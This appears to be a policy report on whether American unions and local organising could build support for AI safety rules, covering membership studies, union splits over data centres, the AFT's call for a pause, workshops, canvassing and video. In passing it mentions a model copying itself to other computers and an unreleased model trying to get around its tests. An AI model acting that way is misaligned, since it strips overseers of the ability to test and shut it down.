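A survey that questions the same people repeatedly can show whether their views change when they join a union. *The Minimal Effects of Union Membership on Political Behavior* (Yan, 2025) combines 14 such surveys, with 49,638 respondents between 1956 and 2022. It compares changes among people who joined a union with changes among those who did not, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if support for a policy rose by four points among joiners and three points among everyone else, the estimated effect of joining would be one point. This method removes the influence of lasting differences between the groups, such as upbringing.

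Yan found no evidence that joining a union made people meaningfully more liberal or more active in politics. In many cases, the data were precise enough to rule out even modest effects. An earlier version of the work, *The minimal effects of union membership on political attitudes* (Yan, 2023), covered 12 surveys and 59 measures of political, economic and racial attitudes, and found no meaningful effect either immediately or in the medium term. Yan suggests that members may not receive their union's political messages, may ignore them, or may give other considerations more weight. Any of these could also prevent a union's course on AI from changing members' views.

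European research finds that union membership has small effects at most on members' politics. In *A Switch or a Process?*, Hadziabdic and Baccaro (2020) tracked interest in politics, voting and support for labour parties among Swiss workers from 1999 to 2014 and British workers from 1991 to 2014. The difference between members and non-members came mostly from who joined, and less from the experience of membership.

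A study that compares workers' last survey before joining a union with their first one afterwards could miss some changes in attitude. In Hadziabdic and Baccaro's data, some workers' attitudes began to change before they joined, perhaps because they were already spending time with members. Other changes became noticeable only after people had belonged for some time. Hadziabdic and Baccaro also warn that their findings may not apply to the United States, where they describe membership as mostly non-voluntary.

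A later study of Germany and Britain is more discouraging for anyone hoping to reach workers through unions. *The wind of no change* (2024) reports that joining a union moved the average employee slightly to the left but no longer changed the party preferences of working-class members. Hadziabdic's *Turning No Tides*, an earlier version that also covered Switzerland and the United States, described the same pattern. Most of the people who moved left already leaned that way, and they may have moved because they met longer-serving members who were further left.

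This last detail could matter for AI, because regular contact with committed colleagues might strengthen existing support for safety standards in a way that a conversation with a chatbot does not. But party preference differs from commitment to a policy, and no study has tested the idea on AI.

These results may not conflict with the trade studies, because the researchers asked different questions. Yan measured the average effect of joining any union, including one that never mentions politics. Kim and Margalit measured whether members agreed with a particular union on an issue it had discussed with them. Party loyalty may also be much harder to shift than an opinion of a trade agreement that someone had barely thought about. Hadziabdic and Baccaro consider the UAW's reversal the strongest part of Kim and Margalit's evidence, but they note that the union is unusually active and suggest that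 its members, many of whom have little formal education, may be easier to influence than most.

Together, the studies suggest that union membership alone does little to change people's politics, but that a union can probably change members' views on a specific policy if it takes a clear position and keeps talking about it.

### Would members follow a union on AI safety?

Like trade policy, AI safety policy is technical, and few members have time to read the bills, so many may rely on the judgement of an organisation they trust. Someone who has never thought about incident reports from AI developers also has no firm opinion to give up.

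But AI safety policy is much less connected to members' livelihoods than trade is. A car worker can see how imports might close a factory, but a rule requiring developers to test their models for help with biological weapons does not affect anyone's wages. Unions also have less reason to keep raising the subject. Kim and Margalit found that even on trade, the unions with the strongest positions talked about it most. If a union endorses a testing bill as a favour to an ally and never mentions it again, few members will notice.

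The dockworkers are the best reason for optimism that unions can change members' views, because their opinions did not simply follow their pay. But Hadziabdic and Baccaro point out that the dockworkers' union, which Ahlquist and colleagues studied, has unusual market power, a democratic structure and a history of activism on outside causes. A union that members know mainly for its benefits might find it much harder to interest them in how AI models behave.

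Both trade studies measured the effect of belonging to an organisation with an established position, which members heard about through many channels, rather than the effect of a course. A specialist who gives one talk at a union hall cannot expect the same result. Persuading the union's leaders to adopt a position and helping staff to explain it may be more useful, since members would then hear it from their own representatives. Whether leaders would agree depends on what else the union wants, including jobs building data centres.

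A union's influence can also work against advocates. When the UAW changed its position on trade, members became less protectionist. Suppose a union campaigns for limits on AI development, then drops its opposition after a company promises retraining and no layoffs for three years. Its members might drop theirs too, although the promise wouldn't reduce the risks from a more powerful model. Teaching members the reasons for the limits, as well as the union's position, might make their support last longer.

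Researchers could test much of this cheaply by repeating the comparison used for car workers. They could survey members and non-members in the same industry before and after a union endorses an AI testing bill, to see whether only the members' views change. They should also ask whether members had heard of the endorsement. If most hadn't and their views didn't change, that would be better evidence that the union had failed to reach them than that they were unwilling to follow it.

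### How many people unions can reach

In 2025, 10.0% of American wage and salary workers, or 14.7 million people, belonged to a union, down from 20.1% in 1983 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Union Members*, 2026). Another 1.8 million people were not members but had jobs covered by a union contract. Membership rates vary widely by type of work.

| Group | Share in a union, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Local government | 37.8% |
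| All public sector | 32.9% |
| Education, training and library occupations | 32.5% |
| Utilities | 17.8% |
| Transportation and warehousing | 13.6% |
| All private sector | 5.9% |
| Food services and drinking places | 1.8% |
| Professional and technical services | 1.3% |
| Insurance | 1.2% |
| Finance | 0.8% |

Unions are well placed to reach teachers and bus drivers, but they have very few members in finance, insurance and professional services, where much of the work is done at a desk and AI can already do a good deal of it. They also reach few young workers. Only 4.7% of workers aged 16 to 24 were members, compared with 12.6% of those aged 45 to 54.

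The AFL-CIO says it represents nearly 15 million workers, which is more than the government's count of employed members in all unions, including those outside the federation. Its figure presumably includes retirees and other people without a unionised job. They may vote and call legislators, but union stewards won't be able to talk to them at work.

Even a very successful programme would reach a small part of the American workforce. If one union member in ten took a course on AI, the courses would reach 1% of employees. Members could pass on what they learned to relatives and friends, though probably in a shorter and less accurate form. Unions in some other countries could reach a larger share of workers. Kim and Margalit reported in 2016 that a quarter of workers in Britain, a third in Italy and more than half in Norway and Belgium belonged to a union.

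Union membership in the United States also varies by state, from below 5% of employees in some to nearly 25% in others, so a campaign for a state law could reach far more of the electorate in a highly unionised state. Public and private sector unions each have a little over seven million members, even though the private sector is much larger. A campaign that worked only through teachers' and other public employees' unions would therefore miss about half of all union members.

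A union might help pass a safety law through its lobbyists, money and endorsements without changing its members' minds. Yan concludes that researchers should reconsider how unions influence politics, since they do not seem to do it by changing the views of people who join. In that case, educating members about AI might matter mainly because it helps leaders keep their consent, since members will eventually ask what the union's work on model testing has to do with their next contract.

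## Where union interests and AI safety policy agree and conflict

A union member can understand AI risk well and still oppose a safety policy that would cost them work. Suppose an electrician in Virginia who has spent the past three years wiring data centres takes a class on AI and becomes convinced that advanced models could be dangerous. She may support safety tests for the models and still vote against anyone who wants to stop data centre construction. A second class would not change her mind, because she already understands the risk.

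Unions therefore judge a policy partly by how it would affect their members' jobs. In 2026 this concern divided American unions most visibly over data centres.

### Construction unions and AI companies

Data centres have kept many American construction workers employed while other building declined. Private spending on non-residential construction other than data centres was nearly 8% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, according to *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). In July, spending on data centres reached a record $6.5 billion and accounted for all of that month's growth in non-residential construction. Data centre spending over the past two years totalled more than $133 billion.

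Construction workers can earn good hourly pay but often struggle to find steady work. Data centres in Northern Virginia have brought Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers far more hours and hundreds of new apprentices.

The building trades (unions of construction workers such as electricians, plumbers and carpenters) have also made agreements with AI companies. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 such unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI in March 2026 to train construction workers. In April it announced a labour agreement for building a data centre campus in Michigan for Oracle and OpenAI. Mills Rodrigo reports that building trades unions have led opposition to moratoriums on data centres, in the states and nationally.

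Building data centres gives electricians no reason to oppose safety tests, audits or incident reports, since a test that delays a model by three months does not close a building site. Strict limits on AI development are harder for them to accept, because companies that could not train larger models would presumably order fewer data centres. A union that depends on OpenAI's projects might hesitate to support even a mild rule if the company opposed it.

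### Unions against the "AI oligarchs"

Other unions want data centre construction to stop, at least temporarily. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a bill to pause it until federal safeguards are in place. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants backed the bill.

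In April, the leaders of several large unions joined Sanders in Washington to attack "AI oligarchs". Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* reported that Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous". Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers said that a handful of billionaires wanted all the profits. Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* reported that Fain also compared AI to the North American Free Trade Agreement and its "false promises of shared prosperity". The presidents of both national teachers' unions also attended.

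The speakers mostly attacked job losses and the concentration of wealth. Sanders has separately taken up existential risk. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's view that AI will become smarter than humans, and asks how to prevent people from losing control of the planet. But union leaders who share a stage with Sanders do not necessarily endorse everything he wants. At least one of those present, Randi Weingarten of the AFT, did not support a national moratorium on data centres.

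In August, Don Slaiman, the political coordinator of Local 26, wrote in *The New York Times* that the public should support data centres if it wanted to keep streaming films, banking online and talking to chatbots. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union (OPEIU), replied in *The Guardian* in September that labour must unite against building data centres because of the technology they make possible.

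Both unions were defending their members. Electricians are paid to build data centres, while the software that runs in them may replace office workers. Better information could correct any mistake either union made about water use or the number of permanent jobs, but it could not remove the conflict. Both unions belong to the AFL-CIO, and Mills Rodrigo says this kind of disunity is why the federation is reluctant to side with opponents of data centres.

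### The vote on faster permits

In late 2026, unions had to take sides on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a federal law that shortens environmental reviews and limits the time for challenging projects in court. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on 19 November, and the House passed it 249 to 176 on 1 December (McIntosh, 2026, *Lame duck Congress passes permitting reform*). President Donald Trump signed it two days later (CBS News, *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law*).

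The AFL-CIO supported the bill, along with the building trades and the Teamsters, who represent many drivers. The National Education Association, the West Coast dockworkers' union and the flight attendants opposed it. In April, Shuler had condemned the race to advance AI, and by December the federation had helped pass a law that Blum (2026) described in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* as a major boost to the AI boom.

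The law also covers wind farms, solar power, batteries, power lines and gas plants, all of which employ union members, and it requires data centres to pay for the transmission and other infrastructure their electricity demand makes necessary. The AFL-CIO could have supported it for the other projects alone, so its support is not necessarily a reversal. But its choice does suggest that when construction jobs conflict with worry about AI, the federation gives more weight to the jobs.

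*Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA* (Johnson, 2026) publishes the opponents' letters in full, and they contain little about the dangers of AI models. The dockworkers objected to shorter reviews, weaker rights to challenge projects, and data centres on public land, which they feared would strain water supplies and raise energy costs. The flight attendants wrote that voters distrusted AI companies. They asked for local negotiations and minimum standards on jobs and the environment. Neither union asked for model testing. Opposition to data centres is therefore weak evidence that a union would campaign for AI safety policy, although it may make the union's leaders more willing to listen.

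### What the American Federation of Teachers wants

The AFT has gone further towards AI safety policy than the other unions in these disputes, although it took money from AI companies for its teacher training academy. Its position hardened during 2026. Early in the year, Weingarten's *The Race Around AI* asked for safeguards and regulation but said this was not a call for "a ban on AI or a bonfire of the Chromebooks". In May, she called for restrictions on AI tools for students. *Education Week* reporter Sparks (2026) noted that less than a year earlier, the union had wanted a "seat at the table" with the companies.

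On 15 September, Weingarten spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, where the other speakers included Sanders, Shuler and Steve Bannon. Five days later, the AFT published Weingarten's column calling for AI safety to be the priority. VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'* quotes Weingarten as writing that warnings of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction". An earlier column by Weingarten had already mentioned experts' warnings about human extinction.

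On 1 December, Weingarten (2026), in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, set out a much more detailed position:

- an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier AI systems that pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks, until there are enforceable and independently verified safeguards
- a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities in ways that could escape human control
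- enforceable public standards, independent oversight and transparency, in place of voluntary promises by companies
- limits on screens and AI for students, and a ban on using children's data to train commercial models
- training and resources for educators, and a say in how AI enters their classrooms
- a federal investigation of the financial risks from the AI industry's debts

The pause and the ban on self-improvement are among the strictest policies that safety advocates propose. The president of a national teachers' union has now endorsed them in language that many AI safety researchers would recognise. The statement does not specify which systems are dangerous enough to pause or who would verify the safeguards, and a bill would have to specify both.

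Weingarten's refusal to back a data centre moratorium is consistent with this. A government could stop companies from training a dangerous model while builders kept building data centres for hospitals, banks and existing AI services. The AFT also avoids a direct fight with the building trades by targeting the models. The conflict would return if a long pause made investors cancel data centres.

The AFT's members would also have something to lose from a pause. In September, AFT (2026) announced that Weingarten had asked the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, to investigate the AI industry's borrowing, which the union called an "existential threat" to members' retirement security. If pension funds hold shares in AI companies, a pause could trigger the losses that the union fears. Weingarten might reply that a bubble is dangerous with or without a pause and is better deflated early.

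Critics on the left see the union's safety campaign as cover for a partnership with the industry. The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) attacks the school agreement the AFT announced with Microsoft in September. The website is generally hostile to union leaders, but its complaints are specific. It reports that the agreement expires after two years, protects a school district only if the district asks, and excludes general products such as Microsoft 365 and Copilot, which schools use every day. It also says no educators in the union voted on the agreement.

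If that account of the terms is right, the agreement is much narrower than the name "National AI Safety & Privacy Standard" implies. The AFT accepted the companies' money in 2025 but still asked for stricter rules in May, September and December 2026, so the narrow agreement does not show that the funding bought its silence. A pause would directly restrict OpenAI and Anthropic, which both fund the academy. But the union risks little by calling for a pause while Congress seems unlikely to enact one. Lobbying for a specific safety bill, or continuing to ask for a pause after a funder objected, would be stronger evidence of the union's commitment.

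It is also unclear how many AFT members agree. Weingarten, the union's president, wrote the December statement in the first person, and teachers who use chatbots to plan lessons may not share her opinion.

### Comparing the requests

Most union policy on AI still concerns employers. On 30 November 2026, the day before Weingarten called for a pause, the Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other organisations published a brief called *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*. They argue that workers need more power as employers introduce AI in a labour market that already favours them. They ask Congress to strengthen collective bargaining through bills such as the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form a union and negotiate a contract. An earlier brief in the series called for stronger unemployment insurance and a better safety net.

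According to the brief, unions have already won contracts that limit surveillance or protect workers from displacement, but contracts with employers do not govern how AI companies test their models.

The table compares the main requests by what each would probably do.

| Policy | Who mainly asks for it | For a worker whose job AI threatens | For the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger bargaining rights | Unions | A chance to negotiate limits and retraining | Little effect |
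| Better unemployment insurance | Unions | More income after a layoff | No direct effect |
| Notice of AI layoffs | Unions | Time to look for other work | No direct effect |
| Human review of automated decisions | Unions | Some protection against unfair dismissal | Little effect |
| Model testing and outside audits | Safety advocates, AFT president | Little effect | Could catch a dangerous model before release |
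| Incident reports | Safety advocates | Useful if they cover failures at work | Could reveal a problem early |
| Limits on AI development | Some safety advocates, AFT president | Could delay job losses, but cost construction jobs | Could delay dangerous systems |

Outside audits are one request that unions and AI safety advocates share. Weingarten wants independently verified safeguards, and the AFT already asks companies that sell to schools for independently certified commitments. Safety advocates want auditors to examine the most capable models. Neither a union nor a nonprofit can see what happens inside an AI company, so both have reason to want an inspector who can, and audits do not threaten union jobs.

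Unemployment insurance is a separate request because it would help laid-off workers without making any AI model safer. Safety advocates have no reason to oppose it and might support it out of sympathy or to help an ally, but it would not count as progress on catastrophic risk.

A moratorium on new data centres conflicts with the interests of building trades unions because it would take away their members' work. It is also an imprecise safety measure. Companies could continue training models in existing data centres or build new ones abroad, while a hospital might lose computing power that posed no danger. Safety advocates who want to limit AI development may therefore lose less by dropping the moratorium than by turning the construction unions against them. Opponents of data centres would disagree, since many object to the buildings themselves.

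"Human oversight" is harder to classify as agreement or conflict because unions and safety advocates use the term for different things. Axios reported that Teamsters president Sean O'Brien wants the federal government to require a safety driver in every robotaxi. That rule would keep a person in the vehicle and preserve driving jobs. An AI safety researcher may instead mean that engineers can shut down a model that is copying itself to other computers. A union and a safety group could therefore sign the same statement about keeping humans in control but want different laws.

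### Would a coalition hold?

The main argument for a coalition is that each side has something the other lacks. Safety advocates can explain what an audit should check, while unions have members in most legislators' districts and long experience making employers keep promises. Unions commonly object to voluntary corporate assurances, as Weingarten does, and the objection applies equally to a company's promise to test its models.

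Workers may also notice failures that an AI company misses. The Economic Policy Institute argues that workers are best placed to identify how AI affects their jobs. A nurse who sees a system repeatedly overlook infections could report a fault that laboratory tests missed. Such reports would help most with faults that appear in use, since nurses cannot observe an unreleased model trying to get around its tests.

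There is already some agreement on stricter measures. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute supports the Pro-Human Declaration, the joint principles from March. According to daily.dev's summary, *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*, the declaration calls for compulsory off-switches, a ban on self-improving AI, and a moratorium on superintelligence until scientists have shown it to be safe. These measures don't require anyone to stop building data centres. But signing a declaration commits an organisation to very little, and the institute's recent briefs are about bargaining and the safety net.

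The case against a coalition is that union leaders would give up safety policy when negotiations became difficult, because members elect them to protect pay and jobs. Suppose a bill requires both layoff notices and model audits, and its sponsors have to drop one to win the last few votes. A union that gave up the notices would have to explain itself to members who had just lost their jobs, while few members would ask about the audits. Union leaders could therefore agree to drop the audits even if they sincerely cared about preventing a catastrophe.

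The AFL-CIO's support for the permitting law makes this worry more credible, but it is only one case, and the federation gave up no audit or testing rule to get the law. The AFT's agreement with Microsoft raises a different concern. If the critics describe it correctly, it shows that a negotiated "safety" agreement can leave out the products people use most.

Safety advocates could betray unions in the same way. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, four leading AI developers would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). An advocate who cares only about catastrophe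 might accept those terms. A union that had spent years winning protections in state legislatures would have good reason to refuse if the final text put those protections at risk. One safety group criticized the draft even on safety grounds, saying it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Keeping the requests in separate bills would reduce this temptation, because nobody could drop the audits to save the layoff notices. California did this when it passed SB 53 on catastrophic risks in 2025 and its worker protection laws a year later. The drawback is that neither side would have to work for the other's bill, and a union with a small lobbying staff would probably start with its own.

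Unions and AI safety groups could agree before negotiations begin on which provisions neither will abandon, and on what each may do if the other breaks the agreement. Unions are used to bargaining this way with employers. They would still need to explain to their members why audits were among those provisions. A class on AI risk could do that, which is a more specific goal than raising general concern.

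## Teaching and organising in local communities

Nine in ten American employees do not belong to a union, so organisers who want to reach most workers have to find them at libraries, on their doorsteps or online. They can hold workshops, have long conversations with individuals, run deliberative forums or make videos. The methods that reach the most people tend to have the weakest evidence that they change minds. Residents who oppose data centres have built a far larger movement than any AI safety group has, mostly without teaching people about AI.

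### Public workshops

On 27 April 2025, the AI Safety Awareness Project held free 90-minute workshops in several American cities and online. Each included a short talk, live demonstrations and forecasting exercises, according to the project's *AI Safety Workshop Series April 27*.

The slides for a later version, the AI Safety Awareness Project's *Where is AI in 2026 and Where is it Going?* (2026), begin by explaining how AI systems learn from examples and how quickly they have improved. Participants then discuss whether anyone should build AI that matches human abilities, and how people might lose control of it. One slide has them imagine starting work at a kindergarten where the children are in charge. It compares an adult there, who would soon find a way to take over, to a superintelligent system that could do the same to humans.

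Between topics, participants predict future events and compare their guesses with forecasts from the website Metaculus. For example, they estimate the chance that an AI malfunction will cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032. The forecast on the slide is 80%. The exercise is livelier than a lecture, but it also puts pressure on people to agree, because someone who guessed 30% immediately learns that a crowd of forecasters thinks the event is far more likely.

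The slides give 14.4% as the average chance AI researchers assigned to AI causing human extinction. The median was about 5%, and a minority of very high estimates raised the average. A fair facilitator would mention both figures, but the project's facilitators aren't required to have prior knowledge of AI and may not know the median.

The workshop ends by encouraging people to call their senators and representative, but the slides do not name a bill to call about. A separate online session, the AI Safety Awareness Project's *AI Policy and Governance Overview*, covers AI safety policy more directly, including model evaluations, liability, licensing and international coordination. It was the last of six sessions, so anyone who attended only the introduction missed it.

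Attendance has varied widely. The project's event pages list 121 people for an online session and 67 for one in New York in 2026, but four for a library in Austin, two for Phoenix and one for Kansas City in 2025. These figures may be counts of sign-ups, which would include people who didn't attend and miss those who came without signing up. The two largest events were also the most recent, so interest may have grown.

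Partners can help to find an audience, but they don't guarantee one. AI Safety Awareness Project's *AI Safety Week O’ahu Events* (2026) describes a week of free events that the project ran in Hawaii in April 2026 with more than ten local partners. The programme included a session on data privacy and another for kūpuna, or elders. Seattle Public Library's *Understanding AI for Older Adults* (2025) announced a series with the project "by popular demand", but the library then cancelled the first session.

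Workshops cost little, because volunteers lead them, the project supplies the slides and a library can provide the room. They mainly require volunteers' time. If two volunteers each spend four hours preparing, travelling and presenting, a session takes 24 minutes of volunteer time per participant when twenty people attend, and four hours per participant when two attend.

Nobody has shown whether these workshops change people's views. The slides link to a survey near the end, but it cannot measure change unless participants also answered the same questions at the start. The project does not appear to have published any survey results. Until it does, the best evidence comes from the Harvard event, though its audience was already unusually worried about AI.

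General teaching about AI could even have the opposite effect from what safety advocates want. The 169 people who completed one online AI course for the general public knew more about AI afterwards and felt more positive about it, though the 174 who registered but did not finish may have liked AI less than those who did. The AI Safety Awareness Project talks much more about danger than an ordinary introduction would, so its audiences may react differently. A simple survey of them before and after would be a good way to start finding out.

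### Conversations on the doorstep

Deep canvassing means long, non-judgemental conversations, on the doorstep or by telephone, in which both sides share personal experience. The political scientist David Broockman told Scientific American that "the canvasser does very little talking". Canvassers mainly prompt voters to think about incidents in their own lives.

The best-known test took place in Miami. In December 2014, the county banned discrimination against transgender people in housing, employment and public accommodations. Volunteers who feared a backlash went door to door to talk with voters about the law. They asked for voters' opinions and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. Then they asked voters about a time when someone had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to see a similarity with what transgender people go through. Each conversation lasted about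 ten minutes.

To measure the effect, Broockman and Kalla (2016) wrote to 68,378 registered voters, of whom 1,825 completed a survey that seemed unrelated to canvassing. The researchers randomly assigned about half of these respondents to the conversation about transgender people and the rest to one about recycling. Across both groups, 501 people came to the door. The study compared only these people, so everyone in the comparison had opened the door to a friendly stranger, and only the subject of the conversation differed.

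The conversations about transgender people made voters' feelings towards them about 10 points warmer on a standard scale, compared with an 8.5-point improvement in Americans' feelings about gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. The effect was still there three months later and appeared among both Democrats and Republicans.

Three days and three weeks after the conversations, the two groups supported the law equally. The researchers suspected that many people in the recycling group did not know the word "transgender", so they added a definition to the question. Six weeks after the conversations, the voters who had discussed transgender people were 0.36 points more supportive on a seven-point scale. They remained more supportive after watching an advertisement that attacked such laws. A workshop on AI might similarly appear to have no effect on support for "frontier model evaluations"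 if the survey did not explain the term.

Later experiments also found lasting effects. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2020) sent 230 canvassers to talk to 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States about either transgender people or unauthorised immigrants. Exchanging personal stories durably reduced hostility to these groups.

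Ordinary campaigning has a much worse record. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 earlier field experiments on visits, phone calls, post and advertising with nine new ones. The table gives the averages from the earlier experiments.

| Contact | Average effect on votes (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, within two months of the vote | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
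| General election, earlier, measured immediately | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

With an effect of 0.13 percentage points, a campaign changes about one vote for every 800 people it contacts. The average effect in the nine new experiments, which all tested doorstep canvassing, was also zero.

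Kalla and Broockman mainly attribute canvassers' small influence in general elections to party labels. By the last weeks of the campaign, voters know which candidate belongs to their party and have absorbed most of the information they care to remember, so a canvasser has little to add. In a ballot measure or a primary, voters can't see from the ballot which side their party is on, so a new argument can matter more. Contact long before a general election sometimes seems to work too, but the effect fades before anyone votes.

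The volunteers in Miami were also trying to change how people felt about a group, while the election canvassers were trying to change which candidate people chose. Listening may well work better than reciting a candidate's record, but these studies do not prove it, because they differ in subject and outcome as well as technique. Over half of the ballot measure estimates come from one study of mailed leaflets, so even a fairly impersonal method can persuade people when there is no party label to follow.

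A bill to require AI testing resembles a ballot measure more than a candidate, as long as voters do not associate it with one party. Organisers therefore have some reason to hope that ordinary canvassing would increase support for it, though probably by no more than a few percentage points.

Deep canvassing would be harder to adapt. In Miami, almost anyone could remember being judged unfairly. A canvasser talking about AI might ask about a time when an employer or insurer used software to make a decision that nobody would explain. That memory leads naturally to worker protection policy. But it is hard to think of an everyday experience that would help someone imagine losing control of a superintelligent system, so a canvasser might have to do much more of the talking.

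### Professional persuaders and chatbots

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent estimate of how persuasive skilled canvassers are. The researchers hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm to argue for policies in online text chats. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They raised people's agreement with the policies by 6.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political. AI systems raised it by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

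The effects were mostly temporary. The researchers surveyed people again five to ten months after they had talked to canvassers, debaters or members of the public. Among the people surveyed again, the human persuaders' average effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero, and the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9. The deep canvassing results from Miami look better, but Broockman and Kalla stopped measuring after three months, so that effect may also have faded later. A campaign for a law that takes a year to pass should probably plan to talk to people more than once.

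The canvassers were at a disadvantage because they normally meet people in person and here could only type. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying on stories, values or listening more than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. That result is awkward for supporters of deep canvassing, though strangers typing to each other for a few minutes may not develop enough trust for a personal story to matter.

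Facts did seem to help. The more checkable claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds, and this largely explained the chatbots' advantage. Information can therefore change opinions, at least for a while, even if the information deficit model is wrong about why people disagree. But inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and people were poor at noticing them, so organisers cannot rely on an audience to catch their mistakes.

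Professional canvassing is expensive. Hackenburg and colleagues paid the canvassers £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation, the median length in their first experiment, would cost about £33. Volunteers cost much less, but they need training, and many of the people they try to visit won't answer the door. A chatbot would be far cheaper than either, but AI companies could just as easily use one to argue against regulation.

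### Deliberative forums

Deliberative forums, such as the deliberative polls that James Fishkin developed, take more of participants' time than workshops but let them hear both sides. Citizens' assemblies are similar but usually ask their members to agree on recommendations.

The national groups in Stanford's October 2025 event on Colorado's AI law were large enough to give a simple comparison between participants and the control group an 80% chance of detecting a difference in views of about a quarter of a standard deviation. With the much smaller Colorado groups, the same comparison could reliably detect only a difference twice as large. Measuring the same people's views before and after the event would make both comparisons more sensitive.

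A forum tests the proposal more fairly than an advocate's talk because participants hear the case against regulation from someone who believes it. They might leave less supportive of a slowdown than when they arrived, and an organisation should hold a forum only if it is willing to disclose that result.

Suppose a town paid 40 randomly chosen residents $300 each to spend two Saturdays studying AI policy. The payments alone would come to $12,000, and persuading all 40 would not change an election. But the town council might learn something useful about what residents want after studying the subject. Forums like this are better suited to finding out what informed people think than to building mass support.

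### Online video

Video can reach far more people than local teaching. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel together received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that the group sponsored drew 1.8 million. These figures suggest that viewers came for creators they already followed.

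Other groups are also paying to reach wider audiences. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make AI safety content and, according to its application form, plans to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supported experienced creators on condition that 60% of their output during that time dealt with AI's effects on society. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly discusses AI and jobs. Her audience is about 70% women and includes many people in the African diaspora, so she could reach workers who would not attend a talk on AI safety.

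View counts show how many times a video was played, but not whether people watched to the end, understood the argument or agreed with it. One person may account for several views, and many viewers may already have been worried about AI. Hank Green, who made and presented the sponsored *SciShow* episode, told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us, and his viewers could also have remained unconvinced.

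The little evidence from elections is not encouraging. In Kalla and Broockman's review, two experiments tested online advertisements in the last two months before a general election and found effects of 1.1 points and zero. Another study tested Facebook, video and other online advertisements earlier in a campaign, with estimates from −2.3 to 3.0 points. All five estimates were too uncertain to rule out a modest benefit or harm. A long video from a trusted creator might do better than an advertisement, and this would be easy to test fairly. The creator could randomly assign subscribers to receive an invitation to watch a video about either AI or volcanoes, then survey both groups a month later.

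Viewers are also scattered. Suppose 1.6 million views came from a million people, half of them American, and the video persuaded one in 200 to support a testing bill. The bill would gain 2,500 American supporters, or about six in each congressional district. Few members of Congress would notice six calls, though 2,500 supporters in one town might make a difference there.

### The revolt against data centres

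Opponents of data centres have concentrated their supporters in particular places. By spring 2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against data centre projects, more than double the number three months earlier. Local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In May, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their communities.

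On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. Williams (2026), in *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*, reports that all but one went against the industry. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that only one town voted in favour.

These votes did not all have the same force. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) tracked outright bans, limits on electricity use, zoning decisions and purely advisory questions. The result also exaggerates national opposition, because a town that is happy with its data centre has little reason to hold a vote. Gallup's figure is a better guide to national opinion, but the votes show that opponents can win when they organise.

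Most of the reported reasons were local. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions energy bills, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution, and a years-long fight by Black environmental organisers.

In Texas, the argument over data centres was partly about taxes. The state exempts data centres from sales tax, at a projected cost of about $3.3 billion, and Senator-elect James Talarico has called for ending the exemption. According to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, thought rural voters had connected such subsidies with "the same people who are closing our schools".

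### Whether education caused the revolt

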